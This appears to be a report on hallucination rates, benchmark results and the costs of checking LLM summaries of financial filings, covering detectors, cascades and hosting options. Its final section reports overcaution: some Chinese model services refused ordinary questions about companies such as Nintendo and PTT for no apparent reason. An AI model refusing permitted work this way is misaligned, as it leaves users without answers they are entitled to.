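*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarising, cites a review of 30 papers in which only one analysed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, too wide a range to give a typical rate. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* compared products that write up consultations by the number of errors they made and by an "Impact Score" for the errors' severity. Every product made errors, and some made many more than others.

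Instructions can make a large difference in medicine too. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, reviewers classified 1,190 phrases from AI-written hospital reports. They found hallucinations in 1.4% of phrases when the system used a separate prompt for each section of the report, 6.3% when it used a single prompt, and about 19% across the remaining prompting strategies combined. They classified a further 19.7% of all phrases separately as "deductions". In finance, this category would probably include the claim that the Leeds closure caused the restructuring costs, which an auditor would reject.

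AgenticFinBench applies a simple form of severity grading to financial answers. It deducts 3 points for a factual error that does not weaken the answer, 12 for one that weakens an important fact or comparison, and 25 for one that reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation. A response with an error in the most serious group can't score more than 60 out of 100. In one case, the agent DuMate lost 12 points for claiming that a fund's fee paid for active stock selection, when the prospectus described an index fund. On the same scale, a response might lose 3 points for giving the wrong month for Tarnbrook's plant closure and 25 for getting the direction of a change in operating income wrong, although each is a single hallucinated claim.

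### The same families on three tests

The table compares four families on two general tests and AgenticFinBench. Each cell names the model because the scores come from different releases. Vectara's figures are from its November 2025 launch, and the other two columns are from late 2026.

| Family | Vectara: summaries with a hallucination | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate | AgenticFinBench: responses with a hallucination |
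|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3%; Gemini 3 Pro, 13.6% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 12.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, above 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, at most about 57% | Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% to 21.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, above 10% | None in the lowest three | GPT-6 Astra, 0.9% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, close to 3.3% | None in the lowest three | V4.1 Flash, 13.0% to 41.7% |

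The ranges in the last column cover different harnesses. The limit for Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience follows from Artificial Analysis' other scores, which put its net score at 48 and its accuracy at no more than about 66%.

OpenAI's position changes most, partly because the tests count different things. Vectara's classifier is meant to flag any statement that the article doesn't support, even a true one, while AgenticFinBench ignores true additions. In that benchmark, 53.9% of GPT-6 Astra's responses contained at least one claim that was true but ungrounded. Counting those claims as hallucinations would raise its response-level rate from 0.9% to at least 53.9%. The rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi would rise from 41.7% to between 50% and 92%, so Astra's lead would shrink from a factor of almost fifty to less than two, and might disappear. Astra's best result therefore matters more to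 a reader who wants true statements than to one who wants every statement traced to a source.

Google does well on AA-Omniscience because Gemini 4 Argon usually declines when it doesn't know the answer. That advantage nearly disappears on AgenticFinBench, where models can search. Argon wrote about 85 claims per response there, which gave it many more chances to make a mistake than a one-line answer from memory would.

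DeepSeek's fall has a similar explanation. Vectara keeps its summaries short, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 127 claims per response on Pi. On Codex CLI it wrote 70, its claim-level hallucination rate was less than half as high, and its response-level rate dropped to 13.0%. V4.1 Flash also came out about a year after V3.2, so some of the change may come from differences between the models rather than between the tests.

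## What faithfulness costs

A bank can usually make its summaries more faithful by paying for a better model, another check or more of an analyst's time. To decide whether that is worthwhile, it needs the cost of a finished document, including the expected loss from errors that reach the reader:

cost per document = G + K + R + D + p × (1 − s) × L

G is the cost of generating the draft, K is the cost of automatic checks, R is the cost of human review, and D is the cost of delay. The last term is the expected loss, where p is the probability that a draft contains an error, s is the share of faulty drafts that the checks and reviewers catch, and L is the average loss when a faulty document is released.

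L is the hardest to estimate, because it averages over very different errors. Giving the wrong month for Tarnbrook's plant closure might do no harm, while telling a client that operating income rose when it fell could lose the client. But a bank often doesn't need an exact figure, because it can work out how large L would have to be to change its decision and then judge whether the true loss is likely to be above or below that.

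### When the dearer model pays

Suppose model A costs $0.02 per document and makes an error in 10% of documents, while model B costs $0.50 and makes an error in 2%. The same checker catches 80% of the faulty documents from either model. Errors then survive in 2% of A's documents and 0.4% of B's. If everything else costs the same, B is the better buy once a surviving error costs more than

0.48 / (0.02 − 0.004) = $30

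A better checker raises this threshold, because it leaves fewer errors for the dearer model to prevent.

| Faulty documents caught | Errors surviving, model A | Errors surviving, model B | Loss above which B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | $6 |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | $12 |
| 80% | 2% | 0.4% | $30 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.1% | $120 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.02% | $600 |

The table assumes that the checker works equally well on both models. If B's mistakes were subtler and the checker caught only half of them, errors would remain in 1% of B's documents and the threshold would be $48 instead of $30. If it caught none of them, B would never be worth the cost, because errors would remain in 2% of documents from either model.

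The table also leaves out the cost of handling caught errors. Suppose the checker also flags 5% of the sound documents, and an analyst who costs $100 an hour spends three minutes, or $5, on each flagged one. The analyst would see 12.5% of A's documents and 6.5% of B's, so review would cost about 30 cents more per document with A. That lowers the $30 threshold to about $11. If each flagged document took more than $8 of the analyst's time, B would be cheaper even if the errors the checker missed did no harm.

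When a person reads every document, the model's price hardly matters. Ten minutes of the analyst's time costs nearly $17, and the 48-cent difference between A and B is less than 3% of that.

### Measured prices

*AgenticFinBench* estimates that the tokens for each response cost between $0.0076 and $0.9125, a 120-fold range. It scores the quality of responses out of 100, giving credit for covering the right points and deducting for errors.

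| Model and harness | Cost per response | Minutes | Quality | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex CLI | $0.0076 | 2.0 | 78.7 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex CLI | $0.0192 | 14.7 | 88.8 | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | $0.0592 | 2.2 | 87.8 | 41.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex CLI | $0.1731 | 3.6 | 87.7 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | $0.2005 | 0.9 | 84.9 | 10.9% |
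| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | $0.2224 | 3.9 | 85.1 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | $0.3073 | 6.3 | 89.2 | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | $0.5604 | 2.1 | 87.3 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pi | $0.7207 | 2.1 | 88.6 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DSH | $0.9125 | 3.3 | 84.0 | 7.4% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive configuration ranked twelfth of 18. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Codex CLI cost a sixteenth as much as the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored within half a point of it.

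DeepSeek hallucinated in 13.0% of its responses and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.0%. Their quality scores are almost level even after deductions for these errors, because a response loses only 12 points out of 100 for an error that weakens an important fact, and most responses have no errors. A bank that would be harmed by a false figure far more than this deduction reflects should weigh the hallucination rate separately. Moving from DeepSeek to GPT-5.6 Sol costs an extra 29 cents per response and prevents ten faulty responses in every hundred, or about $2.90 for each one prevented. Moving to GPT-6.1 Sol instead costs about $1.50 for each one prevented. If a checker already caught 80% of the errors, these costs would rise to about $14 and $7. Even those amounts are small compared with the cost of correcting a note that has gone to clients.

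The cheapest configuration, GPT-6 Luna, had the second-lowest hallucination rate. GPT-6 Astra did better by only two responses in 230, which could easily be chance, and cost over 70 times as much. Luna also had evidence behind 92.5% of its claims, compared with 83.8% for Astra, so it does well under an auditor's stricter rule. Luna was less thorough, though, and its quality score was more than ten points below the leader's. In this test, a thorough analysis cost more than avoiding false statements. A bank considering Luna would need to include the harm from omissions in p and L.

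In the same results, GPT-5.6 Sol took about four minutes less on Pi than on Codex CLI and cost 41 cents more, or roughly $6 for each hour saved. That is worth paying if an analyst is waiting for the result, but not if the job runs overnight. DeepSeek was also much faster on Pi, but its hallucination rate was three times as high on that harness.

An earlier study, *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found similar price gaps. It tested 17 models on CAIA, a benchmark of 178 research tasks about cryptocurrency markets, where scammers deliberately plant false information. With search engines, market data and other tools, Claude Opus 4 got 57.3% of the tasks right at $1.11 per task, while the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B got 62.9% right at less than a cent per task. GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.4% at 12 cents per task.

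GPT-OSS's lead over Claude depends on how Dai and colleagues scored the answers. They ran each task five times and took the majority answer. On a single attempt, Claude was slightly ahead, 59.6% to 56.2%. Five runs of GPT-OSS would cost only about three cents, so it is cheaper than Claude either way.

Despite its title, the study measures accuracy, not hallucination. A model fails the task if it faithfully repeats a scammer's blog post and passes if it makes a lucky guess. This matters because more than half of the models' tool calls were web or Twitter searches, even though more reliable blockchain data was available. All of these models are now old, so the study is mainly useful as evidence that large price gaps between equally accurate models are not new.

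### Pricing the controls

Token prices fall quickly. On September 8, 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed off-peak prices of $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, and three times as much for the larger V4 Pro. Two days later, DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the new off-peak prices as 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, which the cloud computing company Yotta Labs (2026) lists as $0.15 and $0.60. Input that the system has recently processed and cached costs $0.003 per million tokens.

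The next table applies V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices to a 1,000-token summary of an annual report of 168,000 tokens, the average length in Spörer's collection. The analyst's time is again an assumption.

| Step | What it adds | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write one summary from the whole report | 168,000 input and 1,000 output tokens | 2.6 cents |
| Reason before writing | 8 to 67 times as much output | 0.4 to 4 cents |
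| Sample ten summaries and score one of them twice | Twelve more calls, eleven of them with the report | 28 cents, or 4 cents with caching |
| Retrieve ten passages instead of five, for a single question | 5,000 input tokens | Under 0.1 cents |
| Have an analyst spend three minutes on it | Labour at $100 an hour | $5.00 |

The third row follows the pattern of calls in ECLIPSE, the detector that combines agreement among samples with the effect of the evidence. Singha estimates that its 12 calls cost about one cent per answer at GPT-3.5 Turbo's price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. That implies only about 400 tokens per call, so the estimate is for short passages, not whole filings. Singha also suggests that 50 to 100 samples would give steadier results than ten, which would multiply the cost of sampling by five to ten.

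Small detectors cost even less. FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter verifier, matched GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the price, and a model of that size can check drafts on a machine the bank already owns. A better detector lets fewer errors through whichever model writes the draft, so the bank's best first expense is probably testing a small one on its own filings.

The reasoning row uses the range from Nandula's test on filings, where the extra text reduced undetected errors. Paying more does not always help. In 2025 results on *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of questions answered without documents, models that cost more to run tended to have better net scores, but Claude 4.5 Haiku beat the far more expensive GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

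Retrieving more can also bring no benefit, as when Spörer doubled the number of passages. But in CAIA, where models otherwise had no evidence, tools were well worth their price for GPT-5. They raised its cost per task from 2 cents to 12 and its accuracy from 27.5% to 67.4%. With tools, DeepSeek R1's cost tripled and its accuracy fell from 20.8% to 17.4%.

Every automatic control in the table costs less than three minutes of an analyst's time, so reducing review would save the most. In *AgenticFinBench*, the 10% of questions with the most unconfirmed claims accounted for 38% to 93% of all such claims, depending on the configuration. A reviewer who knew which responses those were could skip most of the rest. However, these figures are known only after the responses have been checked, and the highest come from configurations in which few responses had any unconfirmed claims. The time a bank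 can save depends on how well its detector identifies the bad responses before review.

### Cascades

A cascade uses a cheap model for most documents and a dearer one for the doubtful cases. The cheap model writes a draft, a checker scores it, and the system releases the draft if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the dearer model starts again. If e is the share of drafts that the system escalates, the cost per document is:

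cheap model + checker + e × dearer model

In the example with models A and B, the checker flags 12.5% of A's drafts. Sending those to B brings the average cost to about 8 cents plus the checker, compared with 50 cents for using B throughout. Errors that the checker misses remain in 2% of documents. If B errs in 2% of the drafts it rewrites, the total error rate is 2.25%, almost as good as B alone for about a sixth of the price. But the flagged documents are probably the hard ones, and if they include every document that B gets wrong, the total is 4%.

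The saving is worthwhile only if the checker can tell good drafts from bad ones. A checker that flagged 12.5% of drafts at random would cost the same to run, but 9% of the documents would contain errors. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) makes this point about cascades in general and warns that some published savings seem to leave out the cost of the model that scores the answers.

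*FrugalGPT* (2023), an early cascade for commercial models, trained a small language model to judge whether each answer was good enough. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) cites cost reductions of up to 98% for FrugalGPT and more than 50% for AutoMix, a later system in which the model verifies its own answers. It adds that every escalation requires paying for a complete second answer. If the cheaper model costs half as much as the more expensive one, a cascade that escalates more than half its answers costs more than using the expensive model for everything.

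In the most careful test, *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and ran them on five benchmarks. With the same budget, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing three or more models gave no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

Bouchard also derived a formula that explains why extra models help so little. For two models, the gain in accuracy over escalating the same share of questions at random, averaged over all possible shares, is:

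gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and expensive models. AUROC₁ is the probability that a question the cheap model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC₂ is the same probability for the expensive model, still using the score of the cheap model's answer. Suppose the two models are right 70% and 85% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the score doesn't predict the expensive model's mistakes, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 points. If the score mainly reflects how hard the question is, AUROC₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain drops to 2.5 points because the expensive model also gets many of the questions sent to it wrong.

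In filings, a restated figure or an unusual table can cause both models to make mistakes, as the mortgage in FAITH's shopping centre question did. A second model helps more when the doubt comes from a weakness of the first, such as dropping units or misreading columns.

None of this shows that cascades preserve faithfulness. Bouchard's benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and they include no source document to be faithful to. The scores came from the cheap model's word probabilities or from small predictors trained on its answers, and a model can be very confident when it copies a real figure from the wrong column. For summaries of filings, a detector that reads the source seems a better way to decide which drafts to escalate. There seems to be no published test of such a cascade on filings, so a bank would have to measure the remaining errors itself, in both the drafts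 the system released and those it escalated.

The gate also has to catch the kind of error the cheap model makes. GPT-6 Luna rarely hallucinated in *AgenticFinBench*, but its answers were thin, and a faithfulness detector would pass nearly all of them. A cascade that starts with Luna should escalate answers that leave out required points.

### Hosted and self-run models

A bank can use an open-weight model through its developer's API, through another company that hosts it, or on its own machines. Prices for the same model vary by host. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine hosts with peak prices from $0.135 to $0.30 per million input tokens and from $0.42 to $1.20 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's own peak prices are at the top of both ranges.

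Some providers charge less for work that can wait. Doubleword, which hosts the older V4 Flash, charges about half as much for results within 24 hours as for immediate ones. That suits a bank summarising ten years of filings, but not one reacting to an earnings call. DeepSeek charges double during seven peak hours each weekday, which cover most of the working day in Beijing, so a bank in New York would pay the off-peak rate from morning to evening.

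Running a large model privately is hard to justify on price. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights take up 284 gigabytes, and the bank would normally need several data-centre graphics cards. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour, one day costs $480, which would buy summaries of more than 18,000 annual reports at V4.1 Flash's off-peak price of 2.6 cents per report. Small models are easier to justify because one inexpensive machine can run them.

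The better reason to run a model privately is confidentiality. Sending a published 10-K to an outside service reveals little beyond the bank's interest in the company. A draft earnings release or a client's unpublished accounts may be inside information, and the bank may have no right to send them to anyone. Renting an open-weight model from a host in the bank's own country keeps documents away from a foreign developer, but the host still receives them. The bank would need to check where the host processes them, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them. When the rules forbid any outside processing, a cheaper API is not an option, so the private model should be compared with an analyst working without a model.

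A private copy also stays the same until the bank changes it. TechNode reported that when DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on September 10, 2026, it gave four days' notice that it would send requests for V4 Pro to the new model. DeepSeek dropped that plan before it took effect, but Yotta Labs notes that requests under V4 Flash's old name still work even though DeepSeek has retired that model. A bank that had set its detector's threshold on V4 Flash's drafts could therefore be applying it to another model's drafts without realising.

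Refusals can also depend on the host. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions that Kimi K2.6 answered through an intermediary. According to Spörer, eight were about Kweichow Moutai, four about the Chinese state-owned Industrial Bank and two about Ralph Lauren, whose annual report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The other six were about Nintendo, whose report has no politically sensitive content. Zhipu's API also refused questions about Ralph Lauren, and one about the Thai company PTT for no apparent reason.

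Kimi's filter was evidently in the service rather than the model, so a private copy would probably have answered. It is unclear whether the same is true of the DeepSeek models that refused questions about Kweichow Moutai, because Spörer reached them only through DeepSeek's own API. Three other Chinese models refused nothing, but Spörer reached them all through intermediaries, so their developers' own services might still filter questions. A bank should test the exact service it plans to use on companies it covers, and send any refused question to a second model. Refusals were so few that the second model would add almost nothing to the bill.
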